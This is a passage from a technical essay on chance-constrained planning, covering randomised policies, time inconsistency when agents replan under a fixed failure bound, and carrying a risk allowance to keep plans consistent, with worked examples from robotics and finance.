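Just before the coin toss, the execution risk after a loss is $0.64 \times 0.4 + 0.36 \times 0.2$, or about 0.33. Once the coin has landed, the risk is either 0.4 or 0.2, and it is 0.4 in 57.5% of all runs. An auditor who evaluates the policy at the decision point will report 0.33, so the audit report should give the risk of each action separately. The randomised plan has slightly more total avoidable risk than the deterministic plan (0.115 against 0.095), but spreads it over many more runs, at a lower level in each.

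The planner can also randomise before the run begins. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), the planner draws one deterministic policy at random and follows it throughout, which does no worse than randomising along the way. Conversely, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) notes that for every such mixture, a policy that chooses its actions step by step gives the same distribution of states and total costs.

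The timing of the draw doesn't change the prior risk, but it can matter a great deal to an auditor. In the lottery, an early draw selects the plan with a prior risk of 0.365 about 64% of the time. An auditor who arrives just after such a draw would have to reject that plan, because its risk exceeds the bound of 0.3. The mixture meets the bound only if the draw counts as part of the run. Anyone who writes an overall bound and permits randomisation should therefore specify whether the bound applies before or after the draw.

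An optimal policy can still involve a coin toss when the limit is imposed at more points. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) requires that, from every safe state, the agent remains safe for a fixed number of further steps with high probability. The paper proves that there is an optimal policy that chooses between two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin. The limit applies to the average over the toss, so one of the two actions can exceed it. Coin-tossing policies also improved on existing learning algorithms under the same safety limits in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

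The gain from randomising may be small in practice. Lu and Yi tested battery controllers on a simulated power network, where the probability of excessive line overload had to stay below 15%. One approach was to limit the expected overload strictly enough to guarantee this. Under that limit, the best deterministic policy had a return of 4.452, and choosing randomly between policies at the start raised it to 4.455. Applying the probability limit directly gave a larger gain, with a deterministic policy reaching 4.464.

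There also seem to be good reasons to avoid randomising altogether. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) points out that deterministic policies are often easier to implement, verify and explain, and that randomness raises concerns about accountability when safety is at stake. In health care, for instance, randomising between treatments could create liability problems. But an operator who uses a deterministic policy should look out for branches like the lottery win, where the planner may have put risk only because it fitted within the bound.

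### When a run has already gone badly

Risk can also build up in unlucky branches, for example when the run continues after a failure. The bound limits the probability of at least one failure, so after the first one, the agent's actions can't change whether the run counts as failed.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* makes this explicit with a binary variable that records whether the run has been safe so far. The algorithm gives the policy a bonus of $\lambda$ if the variable is still "safe" at the end of the run. After a failure, the policy can no longer earn the bonus, so it only minimises its ordinary costs. An underwater vehicle that has strayed into a protected zone once may as well cross it on every remaining leg where that is shorter.

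Because failures after the first add no penalty, the planner also behaves differently before any failure. If each of ten crossings would save an hour, a planner deciding whether to make the first one weighs $\lambda$ against ten hours, because the other nine would add no further penalty. And if the lowest achievable risk has risen to 0.9, ignoring safety entirely can add only 0.1. At $\lambda = 50$, any gain in reward above 5 justifies doing so, whereas in a branch that could be perfectly safe the gain would have to exceed 50. The paper calls such policies "controversial" for many applications, since they may choose actions that are likely to violate safety when all the safe ones sacrifice a lot of reward.

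The method of Ono and colleagues adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unsafe step, including those after the first. Counting every unsafe step overstates the failure probability, but an operator who thinks ten intrusions are worse than one might prefer it. If failure destroys the vehicle, there are no later unsafe steps to count.

A different problem comes up when an agent has fallen behind and can reach its goal only by taking a large risk. Suppose a survey vehicle is rewarded only if it collects ten samples. In 80% of runs it is on schedule and can finish without any risk. In the other 20% it can finish only by crossing a reef, where it has a 25% chance of being lost. Taking more risk would not increase the reward in the runs that are on schedule, so the planner allocates the whole 5% bound to the late ones ($0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$).

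In some problems, missing the goal is the failure. *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2016) studies agents that maximise the probability of keeping their total cost within a threshold, such as an electric car driver who wants to avoid running out of charge. The best action then depends on the total cost so far. Suppose the motorway uses exactly 10 units of charge, while a back road uses 6 units with probability 0.4 and 16 with probability 0.6. With 11 units left, the driver should take the motorway. With 9 left, the motorway is certain to fail, so the back road is better even though it uses more charge on average.

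The driver with 9 units has an unavoidable execution risk of 0.6. If all that matters is getting home, the back road is the safest choice. It looks much worse if the size of the shortfall matters, because an unlucky trip on the back road leaves the car 7 units short, while the motorway leaves it only 1 unit short.

Forbidding randomisation does not cause this kind of gambling. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) study agents that maximise a quantile of their total reward over a fixed number of steps. They reduce this problem to minimising the probability of falling short of a target, and prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal, provided it can take into account how far the agent still is from the target.

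### Value-at-risk limits in finance

Banks and funds have for decades used a closely related constraint, a limit on value at risk. A portfolio's value at risk is the level that its loss over a given period exceeds with only a small probability $\alpha$. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out how a manager who maximises expected utility would invest under such a limit. In its model, the manager's wealth at the end of the period must be above a floor with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

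The manager can buy protection against each possible state of the market separately, and protection costs most per unit of probability in the worst states. Since the limit lets the manager go unprotected with probability $\alpha$, the cheapest way to comply is to drop the protection that costs most per unit of probability, as in the allocation problem above. The manager therefore insures fully against moderately bad markets and leaves the very worst ones uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly $\alpha$. The set of uninsured states depends only on $\alpha$ and market prices, not on the manager's wealth or attitude to risk.

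The limit makes the worst losses larger. Protection against moderately bad markets costs money, and the manager pays for it partly by accepting less wealth in the worst markets than a manager with no limit would have. Basak and Shapiro show that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, the expected size of these extreme losses is at least as high with the limit as without it.

The manager also gambles when behind. In a numerical example with $\alpha$ at 1% and a floor at 90% of initial wealth, suppose the market has fallen close to the point where insurance stops by halfway through the period. The manager then holds considerably more stock than an unconstrained manager would, because a recovery could still lift the portfolio to the floor. If the market has fallen much further, the gamble is no longer worthwhile and the two managers invest alike.

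Basak and Shapiro say these problems arise because a limit on the probability of a loss ignores its size. When they instead limit the expected value of losses below the floor, weighted by market prices, the manager partly insures the worst states, loses less in them than an unconstrained manager, and never holds more stock than an unconstrained manager. This remedy does not help a robot whose only possible failure is its own destruction, because all its failures are the same size. It is more relevant to a vehicle that can damage a protected zone a little or a lot.

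The strength of the effect depends on how prices move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add sudden price jumps to the model and find that the manager moves closer to full insurance, which reduces the extra losses in the worst markets.

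## What goes wrong when the agent replans during the run

So far the agent has followed one policy from launch to the end of the run. A complete policy needs an instruction for every possible history, which is often too much to compute in advance, so many real agents make a plan, act on it for a while, and then make a new one from wherever they have ended up. Each new plan needs a limit on risk. The operator's 5% limit applied to the whole run as assessed at launch, and it isn't obvious what the limit should be three hours later. Much of the trouble with replanning comes from leaving it at 5%.

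### Bellman's principle with and without a constraint

In an ordinary MDP, the tail of an optimal plan is optimal for the tail problem, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. To see why, suppose the agent reaches a certain history with probability $p$, and a different continuation would yield $g$ more expected reward from there. Switching to that continuation would raise the expected reward of the whole run by $pg$ without changing the other branches, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

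An overall bound can block the swap. If the better tail adds $x$ to the execution risk, it adds $px$ to the prior risk, and the policy may then break the bound. In that case, the planner could not choose the better tail at the start. The bound can also rule out the policy's own tail. If that tail has an execution risk above 5%, a planner that poses the original problem again at that history has to reject it. Both are cases of time inconsistency.

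Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, trace the inconsistency to what the agent observes. They start from a problem without constraints, where the original strategy stays optimal at every later time. Consistency is lost when they add a limit on the probability of some event at the final step and keep the limit at the same level in all the later problems, a choice they call naive. At the start, the limit applies to an average over all the states the agent might be in by time $t$, but an agent that replans at time $t$ sees only the one state it is in. Consistency returns if the planner bases its decisions on both the current state and the probability distribution over states that the original plan predicted, but that distribution is usually too large to compute with.

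An agent may also change its plan for reasons other than time inconsistency. If it stored only a list of actions, such as "north for an hour, then dive", an unexpected current will usually make some other list better. A policy avoids this problem because it gives an action for each state. The agent may also learn that its model was wrong. Time inconsistency can occur even when the model is perfectly accurate. The original policy already includes an instruction for the event, but the agent chooses a different action when it replans.

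### Haviv's example and a reply to it

In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that a constrained MDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Because no other policy is optimal, choosing a different optimal policy can't avoid the violation. In his example, the optimal policy takes the $10 action at state $y$, but an agent that replans there switches to the $20 action and exceeds the overall limit of 12.5% of time spent in bad states.

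The result concerns multichain MDPs, in which the agent can end up in one of several regions it can never leave. Even a mission that ends in either success or the loss of the vehicle has this structure.

Chong and colleagues reply with a question: does the tail have to be optimal for the *same* problem? A common statement of the principle requires only that the remaining decisions be optimal given the state the agent has reached. They prove that the tail is indeed optimal once the limit changes to reflect what the rest of the plan uses. For a failure bound, the new limit comes from the same calculation that capped the survey aircraft's risk in bad weather. If the run enters a branch with probability $p$, and everything outside the branch (including earlier failures) contributes $K$ to the prior risk, then the execution risk $r$ in the branch has to stay within a risk allowance:

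$$r \le \frac{\Delta - K}{p}.$$

In Haviv's example, the region without choices contributes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to the overall failure probability, out of the 0.125 allowed. Dividing the remaining 0.025 by the 0.5 probability of reaching $y$ gives a limit of 0.05 at $y$. Only the $10 action meets this limit, since it leads to bad states 5% of the time. An agent that replans at $y$ with this limit therefore chooses the same action as in its original plan.

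Chong and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to prove their theorem for long-run averages. For a finite run, the swap argument is enough. Swapping the planned continuation for any other that stays within the allowance keeps the whole policy within $\Delta$, so if another continuation earned more than the planned one, the planner would have chosen it at the start.

The reply restores consistency, but Chong and colleagues suspect that it would not satisfy Haviv. The allowance at $y$ is tight only because of what happens in a region that the agent, by then, knows it will never enter. They cite Alexander Shapiro's stricter idea of time consistency, under which decisions should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. An adjusted limit fails that test because it is calculated using the risk in branches the agent did not take. It can also be far too loose in unlikely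 branches. In the lottery, for instance, the allowance after a win is $(0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.2)/0.1 = 1.2$, which permits certain bankruptcy.

Haviv proposed imposing the limit on every individual run, with probability one, instead of on the average over runs. A policy then satisfies the constraint at the start exactly when it satisfies it at every state it can reach, so a replanner has no reason to reject it. But Haviv notes that no policy qualifies in his example, because half of all runs land in the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. The proposal is even stricter for failure probabilities, since a single run either fails or doesn't, and a 5% limit on each run therefore amounts to forbidding failure altogether.

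Chong and colleagues suggest that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions. The agent at $y$ has no control over the region it didn't enter, so the designer should drop that region from the constraint and limit only what follows $y$. The $20 action is then right whether judged from the start or from $y$. This is close to the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable risk, and it seems fairer to the agent. However, the overall average is now 15%, which is too high for an operator who needed 12.5% across all runs.

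### The cave: a good plan that the rover should not follow

Haviv's replanner takes more risk than the original plan, whereas the replanner in Ho and colleagues' cave example takes less. In the simplified version they use for their calculations, the rover chooses at the start between a safe commitment, which earns 10 with expected damage of 5, and heading for tunnel A, which earns 12 if the rover goes through it. On the way to A, the rover takes a sensor reading, which is equally likely to be "rocky" or "not rocky". The expected damage in A is 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "not rocky".

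The plan "go through A whatever the reading" has an expected damage of

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

which is exactly the bound, and it earns 12. Every other permitted plan earns less, including those that turn away from A after one of the readings and those that randomise. So the best plan at the start sends the rover into A even after a bad reading.

A rover that replans after reading "rocky" picks tunnel B instead, because it has done no damage yet and the limit is still 5. This is better for the wheels, but the rover gives up the 12 that made A worth heading for. The first plan was the best one only if the rover followed it through. Ho and colleagues point out that a rover that intends to replan would earn more on average by making the safe commitment at the start. In their tests on this example, replanning at every step cut the average reward from 12 to about 6.

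Adjusting the limit as Chong and colleagues propose would remove the conflict. After "rocky", the allowance is $(5 - 0.5 \times 2)/0.5 = 8$, so the replanner keeps to the plan and drives into A. This is a solution if the problem was that the rover changed its plan, but not if the problem was that it wrecked its wheels when a gentler tunnel was available, because the original plan and the replanner now both send it into A.

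Ho and colleagues are concerned with the second problem. They use the term "stochastic self-destruction" for a policy under which the agent, after some histories, knowingly exceeds the cost limit to gain reward even though an alternative within the limit is available. Chance determines whether a run reaches such a history, and in the cave half of all runs do. The term does not cover a high cost that the agent could not avoid, such as the rover's if both tunnels had been full of rocks. In the terms used for failure bounds, self-destruction requires an execution risk above $\Delta$ at a point where the lowest achievable risk is below it.

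They blame the formulation rather than the solver. In the cave, the plan that enters A after either reading is the unique optimum of the problem as stated, so any exact algorithm must return it. Forbidding randomisation doesn't help, because the plan is already deterministic. A weaker algorithm may fail to find such a plan, as a penalty-based planner would in the lottery, but nobody should rely on a solver's failures for safety.

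The formulation also makes the problem awkward to solve by dynamic programming, which normally finds the best decision in each branch separately and then combines the results. Here the planner can't decide whether to enter A after "rocky" without knowing how much expected damage the plan does after "not rocky", which is 2 units. If it were 3, the plan would exceed the bound, and entering A after "rocky" would no longer be allowed, even though the tunnel and the reading would be the same.

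### A bound that starts afresh each time

In the cave, keeping the limit fixed made the rover more cautious, but the effect depends on the branch. A replanner that applies $\Delta$ again must cut the risk on branches where the original plan's conditional risk was above $\Delta$, and may raise it on branches where that risk was below $\Delta$. Raising the risk is dangerous because it can happen repeatedly.

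Suppose a survey vehicle has to get past ten reefs. It can cut across each one, saving an hour at a 5% risk of being lost, or go round it safely. Under a 5% overall bound it can afford to cross one reef, and it plans to cross the nearest and go round the other nine. It survives the crossing. The plan now has no risk left in it, so when the vehicle replans with a fresh 5%, it finds that it can afford to cross the next reef as well. After ten crossings its probability of having been lost somewhere along the way is

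$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The vehicle never held a plan with a risk above 5%, so an operator who inspected all ten plans would have had to approve every one. The probability of losing the vehicle would be above 50% with 14 reefs and 92% with 50.

If an agent plans $k$ times and each plan keeps to $\Delta$, then its risk of failing before it next replans is at most $\Delta$ each time, so its total risk is at most $1 - (1-\Delta)^k$. The reef example reaches this limit because each plan takes all its risk immediately. If the vehicle had planned to cross the *last* reef instead, and had stuck to that choice each time it replanned, the total would have stayed at 5%. Renewing the bound does damage when the agent has already taken some of the risk it allows. It is harmless if the agent replans before anything can go wrong, say after a weather report on the launch pad, provided that the agent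 can meet the bound in all weathers.

Axelrod and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a robot that has to pass three obstacles under a collision risk limit of 0.3. Its first path has respective collision probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.3. Once the robot has passed the first obstacle, that risk is gone, and it switches to a riskier path with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 at the other two, which also add up to 0.3. They note that even not having collided is information, and that a robot that changes its path in response has to account for the risk it has already taken.

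The paper gives the overall collision probability as 0.51. That number seems to be $1 - 0.7^2$, which would be correct if the robot had run the full 0.3 risk of its first path and then another 0.3. But it left the first path after running only the 0.2. With the probabilities printed in the figure, the total is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44,$$

or $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.42$ if collisions with the two remaining obstacles are independent. The argument survives the correction, since both totals are well above 0.3.

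Replanning with a fresh 5% bound at every stop is itself a policy, since it assigns an action to every history. It therefore has a prior risk, which is 40% for the survey vehicle. The 5% that the planner reports at launch is the risk of a different policy, which the vehicle will not follow.

An auditor can measure the difference from the logs. As long as an agent keeps to one policy, its execution risk doesn't drift up or down on average, so any drift must come from the replanning. At the $i$-th replanning, let $J_i$ be the execution risk of the new plan minus that of the old plan, both computed at the same history. If $R_0$ is the risk of the first plan, then

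$$P(\text{failure}) = R_0 + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i J_i\Big].$$

The vehicle's first plan has a risk of 0.05. After each of the first nine crossings, if it survives, the old plan's risk is 0 and the new plan's is 0.05, so $J_i = 0.05$. Weighted by the chance of surviving that long, the jumps add up to about 0.35, which brings the total to 0.40 again. In the robot's case, the old path has a remaining risk of 0.1 after the first obstacle and the new path has 0.3. A replanner that makes an agent more cautious produces negative jumps instead. If the jumps average out at zero or below, replanning has not pushed the failure probability above what the first plan promised. (All of this assumes that the model is accurate, since a wrong model gives wrong values for both plans.)

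### When replanning makes things worse for certain

The rover loses reward on average by replanning, and the survey vehicle takes on more risk than the operator allowed. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) shows a worse case, in which an agent that always follows the latest optimal plan can be certain to end up with a worse outcome than it would have had under a simple fixed plan.

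Their example is a trip from A to C. The traveller can drive to B or to B′ first, each 10 minutes away, and a 5-minute road leads from B′ to B. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller finds out which on reaching B or B′. The road from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The road from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic, but in busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2.

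Osogami and Morimura limit an entropic risk measure, a formula that gives heavy weight to rare long delays. An ordinary failure bound leads to the same result. Count a trip of more than 130 minutes as a failure, and let the bound be 5%:

| Plan | Normal traffic | Busy traffic | Expected time | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 72 | 0 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 4% |
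| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 77 | 0 |
| A–B′, then via B if normal, straight to C if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 4% |
| A–B′, then straight to C if normal, via B if busy | 70 | 125 | 81 | 0 |

The best plan has an expected time of 71.2 minutes and starts by driving to B′. If traffic turns out to be normal, the plan continues via B, and a traveller who replans makes the same choice. If traffic is busy, the plan is to drive straight to C, but the risk of failure on that road is now 20%, which exceeds the bound. A traveller who replans must therefore go via B in this case too. The resulting route, A–B′–B–C, takes 5 minutes longer than A–B–C in both normal and busy traffic. The only reason to go to B′ was the direct road to C in busy traffic, which the replanning traveller never takes.

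The replanned decision is defensible in itself. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) compares this traveller with a second one who starts the trip at B′ in busy traffic, under the same limit on risk. The second traveller is right to go via B. The first is now in the same place with the same roads ahead, so it's hard to say why the two should behave differently. Yet they must behave differently if each is to follow an optimal plan.

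The 2012 paper also gives conditions that rule out such cases. One requires that any policy that satisfies the constraint today still satisfies it tomorrow, whatever happens in between. A rule such as "the trip must never be able to take more than 130 minutes" meets this condition, because new information cannot raise the longest possible time. A limit on failure probability does not meet it, because new information can raise the risk. If a plan uses the whole of $\Delta$ and news arrives before anything can fail, the execution risk after the news still averages $\Delta$ across the possible news. Unless the risk is the same whatever the news, some possible news leaves the agent above the bound.

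The objective must also meet a condition, and some popular measures of risk fail it. In the 2015 version, the traveller has no constraint and minimises conditional value at risk, here the average time over the worst 20% of outcomes. The two plans that do best on this measure at the start both go to B′, and once the traveller is there, going via B in all traffic does best. The traveller loses the same 5 minutes. So replacing a failure bound with an objective that covers the whole tail of bad outcomes is not enough by itself to make replanning safe.

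### Diagnosing a replanning agent from its logs

The two effects of a fixed limit can look alike to an observer, since in both cases the agent changes its plan partway through a run. To tell them apart, the agent should log the execution risks of the old and new plans each time it replans, along with the lowest achievable risk from that history. Logging the expected reward of both plans also helps.

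The planner also needs a rule for what to do when it finds no permitted plan, and published algorithms sometimes lack one. When Ho and colleagues reimplemented an existing planner for comparison, its description didn't cover the case in which the agent had already used more than its allowance, so they made it choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to check |
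|---|---|---|
| After bad news that the model had foreseen, the agent switches to a safer plan | The first plan ran more than $\Delta$ in this branch, and the replanner applied $\Delta$ again | The old plan's execution risk at that history, against $\Delta$ |
| Every plan meets the bound, but the agent takes a new risk each time it survives one | The replanner renews the bound and ignores spent risk | The first plan's risk plus the average total of the jumps $J_i$ |
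| The agent keeps to its plan in a dangerous branch although a safer option is open | The plan relies on low risk in other branches to meet the overall bound | The avoidable risk at that history |
| The agent often pays for an option, such as a detour, and then doesn't use it | The first plan counted on a later choice that the replanner forbids | The average reward with replanning, against that of the best fixed policy |
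| The planner finds no permitted plan | Every way of continuing exceeds the limit | The lowest achievable risk, against the limit in use |
| The plan changes after an event that the model made almost impossible | The model is wrong | The probability of that event under the old model |
| The plan changes, but its risk and expected reward do not | Two plans are equally good | The expected reward of the old plan under the current limit |

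## Keeping a plan consistent by carrying a risk allowance

An agent that replans with the original 5% limit solves a different problem from the one the operator set at launch. A direct fix is for the agent to carry one extra number, its risk allowance, which is the execution risk that the original plan left for its present situation. Each new plan must then stay within this allowance instead of the overall bound. In effect, the allowance becomes part of the state, along with position and time, and Bellman's principle holds again for this larger state.

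### Updating the allowance

Suppose the agent holds an allowance $\Delta$ and takes an action that causes failure on the next step with probability $r$. Let $\Delta'$ be the average execution risk it can still afford if it survives. Its total risk is then $r + (1-r)\Delta'$, and setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$ and $r = 0.02$, the new allowance is $0.03/0.98$, or 0.0306. Subtracting $r$ without dividing by 0.98 would give 0.03, which is slightly too strict because the 2% of runs that have already failed need no further allowance. If the survey vehicle crosses the first of its ten reefs at a 5% risk, its allowance falls to zero. It then has to go round the other nine, and its overall risk stays at 5% instead of rising to 40%.

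$\Delta'$ is an average over everything the agent might learn on the next step, so the planner still has to divide it among the branches. If survival leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid \text{safe})$, the allowances $\Delta_{s'}$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid \text{safe})\,\Delta_{s'} \le \Delta', \qquad \Delta_{s'} \ge er_{\min}(s').$$

The second condition is there because no policy can keep to an allowance below the lowest achievable risk.

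In the survey aircraft example, the overall bound is 0.04 and the first leg carries a risk of 0.01. After that leg, $\Delta' = 0.03/0.99$, or about 0.0303. The planner could assign 0.005 to clear weather and 0.13 to bad weather, which lets the aircraft fly on through bad weather at a risk of 0.12. It could also assign 0.0303 to both, but then the aircraft has to turn back in bad weather, at a risk of 0.03. Both divisions respect the bound, and under either one, replanning with the assigned allowance gives no reason to depart from the plan. A planner whose objective is to collect the survey data will choose the first.

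The planner has to divide the allowed risk between the branches before learning which one will occur. The adjusted limit of Chong and colleagues, $(\Delta - K)/p$, gives a branch all the allowed risk that the rest of the plan leaves unused. For the aircraft, this limit is 0.1315 in bad weather and 0.0079 in clear weather. If replanners in both branches used their full limits, the overall risk would be 0.0423, because both would have used the same 0.0023 of slack.

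We can think of the allowance as a stake in a series of fair bets. Huynh and colleagues prove that a policy meets a failure bound exactly when there is a stake that starts at the bound, stays between 0 and 1, has an expected next value equal to its current value, and equals 1 at the end of every run that fails. The survival update is one such bet, in which the stake becomes 1 with probability $r$ and $\Delta'$ otherwise. This turns a limit on an average over runs into a condition that each run must meet, which is what Haviv wanted, but without forbidding failure.

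Huynh and colleagues motivate their method by saying that a vehicle should be held to a stricter safety requirement when surrounded by obstacles and a looser one in open space. The fair-bet condition does not ensure this. The lowest achievable risk is usually higher among obstacles, so the allowance there may have to be larger.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, use the same device to repair the inconsistency they had helped diagnose in 2010. Their new method tracks one number per constraint, whereas the earlier fix tracked the probability distribution over all states. It yields one set of strategies that is optimal for every starting state and every level of the bound. Strategies that depend only on the ordinary state are computed for the initial bound, so the planner has to recompute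 them if the bound changes.

### Chow and Pavone's dynamic programme

In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, Chow and Pavone (2015) show how to choose the actions and the division of the risk allowance together. For a bound on failure probability, their method works as follows.

1. Compute the lowest achievable risk $er_{\min}(s)$ for every state and step, using the backward pass for an agent that cares only about survival.
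2. Define $V_t(s, \Delta)$ as the highest expected reward from state $s$ at step $t$ among policies with an execution risk of at most $\Delta$. If $\Delta < er_{\min}(s)$, no policy qualifies and the value is $-\infty$. At the end of the run the value is 0.
3. Work backward. For each state and each allowance, choose an action $a$ *and* an allowance $\Delta_{s'}$ for every safe next state, so as to maximise the immediate reward plus $\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s', \Delta_{s'})$, subject to

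$$P(\text{failure on the next step} \mid s,a) + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} T(s,a,s')\,\Delta_{s'} \le \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{s'} \ge er_{\min}(s').$$

4. During the run, start with the overall bound as the allowance. Take the action stored for the current state and allowance, observe the next state, adopt the allowance stored for it, and repeat.

The inequality in step 3 combines the survival update and the division rule. (Dividing it through by $1-r$ recovers both.)

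The proof that this programme finds the best policy has two parts. First, any optimal policy's execution risks in the next states are a valid choice of allowances, so the programme does at least as well as that policy. Second, joining the best continuations for the chosen allowances gives a policy within the bound, so the programme's value can't exceed what some real policy achieves.

Chow and Pavone illustrate the method with a machine that an operator can maintain or leave alone. Suppose it breaks down with probability 0.05 if maintained and 0.2 if not. If the risk allowance is below 0.05, the problem has no solution. If the allowance is at least 0.05 but below 0.2, the operator has to pay for maintenance. If it is 0.2 or more, doing nothing is best.

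Choosing the allowances takes the most computation. If ten states can follow an action and each can take any of 100 allowance levels, there are $10^{20}$ combinations for a single action at a single state and allowance. Chow and Pavone note that the optimisation can be large and is not convex in general. Under a failure bound, allowing randomisation helps because $V$ then has diminishing returns in $\Delta$, so the planner can divide the allowance by equalising the reward per unit of risk. In continuous spaces, the planner would have to choose a whole function at each step. Huynh and colleagues avoid this for vehicles subject to continuous noise by having the planner choose only how strongly the allowance reacts to each source of noise.

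### Nested risk measures

Chow and Pavone's programme also covers limits on quantities other than failure probability, provided that the quantity is a nested risk measure. Such a measure evaluates risk one step at a time from the end of the run. If $Z_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ is a rule for putting a number on next step's uncertainty, the risk of the run is

$$Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \dots)\big).$$

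Nested measures are time consistent. This means that if two plans cost the same until tomorrow, and whatever happens the first will look no riskier than the second tomorrow, then the first looks no riskier today.

Some popular measures fail this test. Suppose a plan is acceptable when the average cost over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is at most 0. Tomorrow the agent will be, with equal probability, in a state where the cost is certain to be 0 or in one where it is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability. In either state that average is exactly 0, so the plan is acceptable. Today, however, there are six equally likely outcomes: 10, 0, 0, 0, −10 and −10. The worst four average 2.5, so the agent must reject a plan today that it knows it will accept tomorrow. Chow and Pavone give a similar example in their lottery paper.

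Failure probability passes the test, since the average of the conditional failure probabilities is the overall failure probability. Yet replanning under a fixed failure bound is inconsistent, because a consistent measure only guarantees consistent *comparisons between plans*, while a constraint compares one plan's risk with a number. That risk changes as new information arrives, but the bound stays the same. A planner would therefore still need to carry an allowance even with a more sophisticated nested measure.

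It also changes what the bound means. One of Chow and Pavone's examples adds a penalty for above-average outcomes to the expected cost. In the simplest version, with the penalty at full weight, an event with probability $p$ and cost $v$ counts as $pv(2-p)$. If failure has cost 1, a 5% chance of failure that resolves in one step counts as 0.0975. If the same 5% comes from a 10% chance of a storm and then a 50% chance of failure in the storm, the second step counts as 0.75 and the whole as $0.1 \times 0.75 \times 1.9$, or 0.1425. An operator who has to meet a failure rate should probably stay with the plain expectation.

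### The lottery with allowances

The lottery, in which the overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3, is small enough to solve by hand. After a win, the best action is to squander if the allowance is at least 1 and to save if it is between 0.05 and 1. After a loss, it is to squander if the allowance is at least 0.4 and to save if it is between 0.2 and 0.4. At the start, the planner chooses allowances $\Delta_W$ and $\Delta_L$ with

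$$0.1\,\Delta_W + 0.9\,\Delta_L \le 0.3.$$

An allowance of 0.4 after a loss would add 0.36 to the overall failure probability, which alone exceeds the bound, so the agent has to save there. Allowances of 1.0 after a win and 0.2 after a loss average $0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28$, which is within the bound, and they recover the best deterministic plan, which has a value of 14.

Chow and Pavone write costs as negative rewards, so their own constraint admits −14, and the −12 they print for always saving is an error. It seems to come from the minimisation at the start and not from the method. They also derive a formula for updating the allowance, which shifts it by the same amount as the optimal plan's execution risk shifts. With the plan that always saves, the formula gives 0.165 after a win and 0.315 after a loss, and saving is then the right choice in both cases. With the plan worth 14, it gives

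$$0.3 + 1 - 0.28 = 1.02 \quad \text{after a win}, \qquad 0.3 + 0.2 - 0.28 = 0.22 \quad \text{after a loss},$$

and these allowances lead a replanner to squander after a win and save after a loss, as planned.

In the corrected example, the consistent optimal plan makes bankruptcy certain after a win, and an agent that carries its risk allowance will follow that plan. An agent that replanned with the fixed limit of 0.3 would save instead. The example as printed wrongly suggests that carrying an allowance turns a reckless plan into a prudent one. Carrying an allowance makes the agent do what it planned, but it does not even out the risk between branches. That requires a separate limit on the allowances themselves.

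### Other things an agent can remember

Instead of a risk allowance, an agent can carry a fixed penalty for failure, $\lambda$, which the planner finds at the start. If the agent always maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the probability of failure, it faces an ordinary MDP and Bellman's principle applies. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* works this way, so its agent has to remember $\lambda$, whether the run has been safe so far, and which of two policies it drew at the start. An agent that forgets the draw can take too much risk. In the lottery, $\lambda$ is 50, which makes squandering and saving after a loss equally good. A replanner that remembers only $\lambda$ could squander after every loss and raise the overall risk to 0.365.

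The agent has to remember more if the objective changes. Schmid and colleagues observe that a standard policy may deliberately abandon some runs because failing adds little cost, and they propose counting only the cost of safe runs. Their agent then has to track its total cost so far as well as its risk allowance. In a simulated delivery task with a required success probability of 0.6, the new objective lowered the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7.

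Learning agents can also benefit from a memory. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, give the policy an input that ranks its accumulated cost among the costs it might have had by that point. In a ten-step example with a cost limit of 15, this memory raised the best reward from 9.40 to 13.93 when the limit applied to the average cost over the worst 10% of runs. It made no difference when the limit applied to the average cost over all runs, where the best reward was 15.00 either way.

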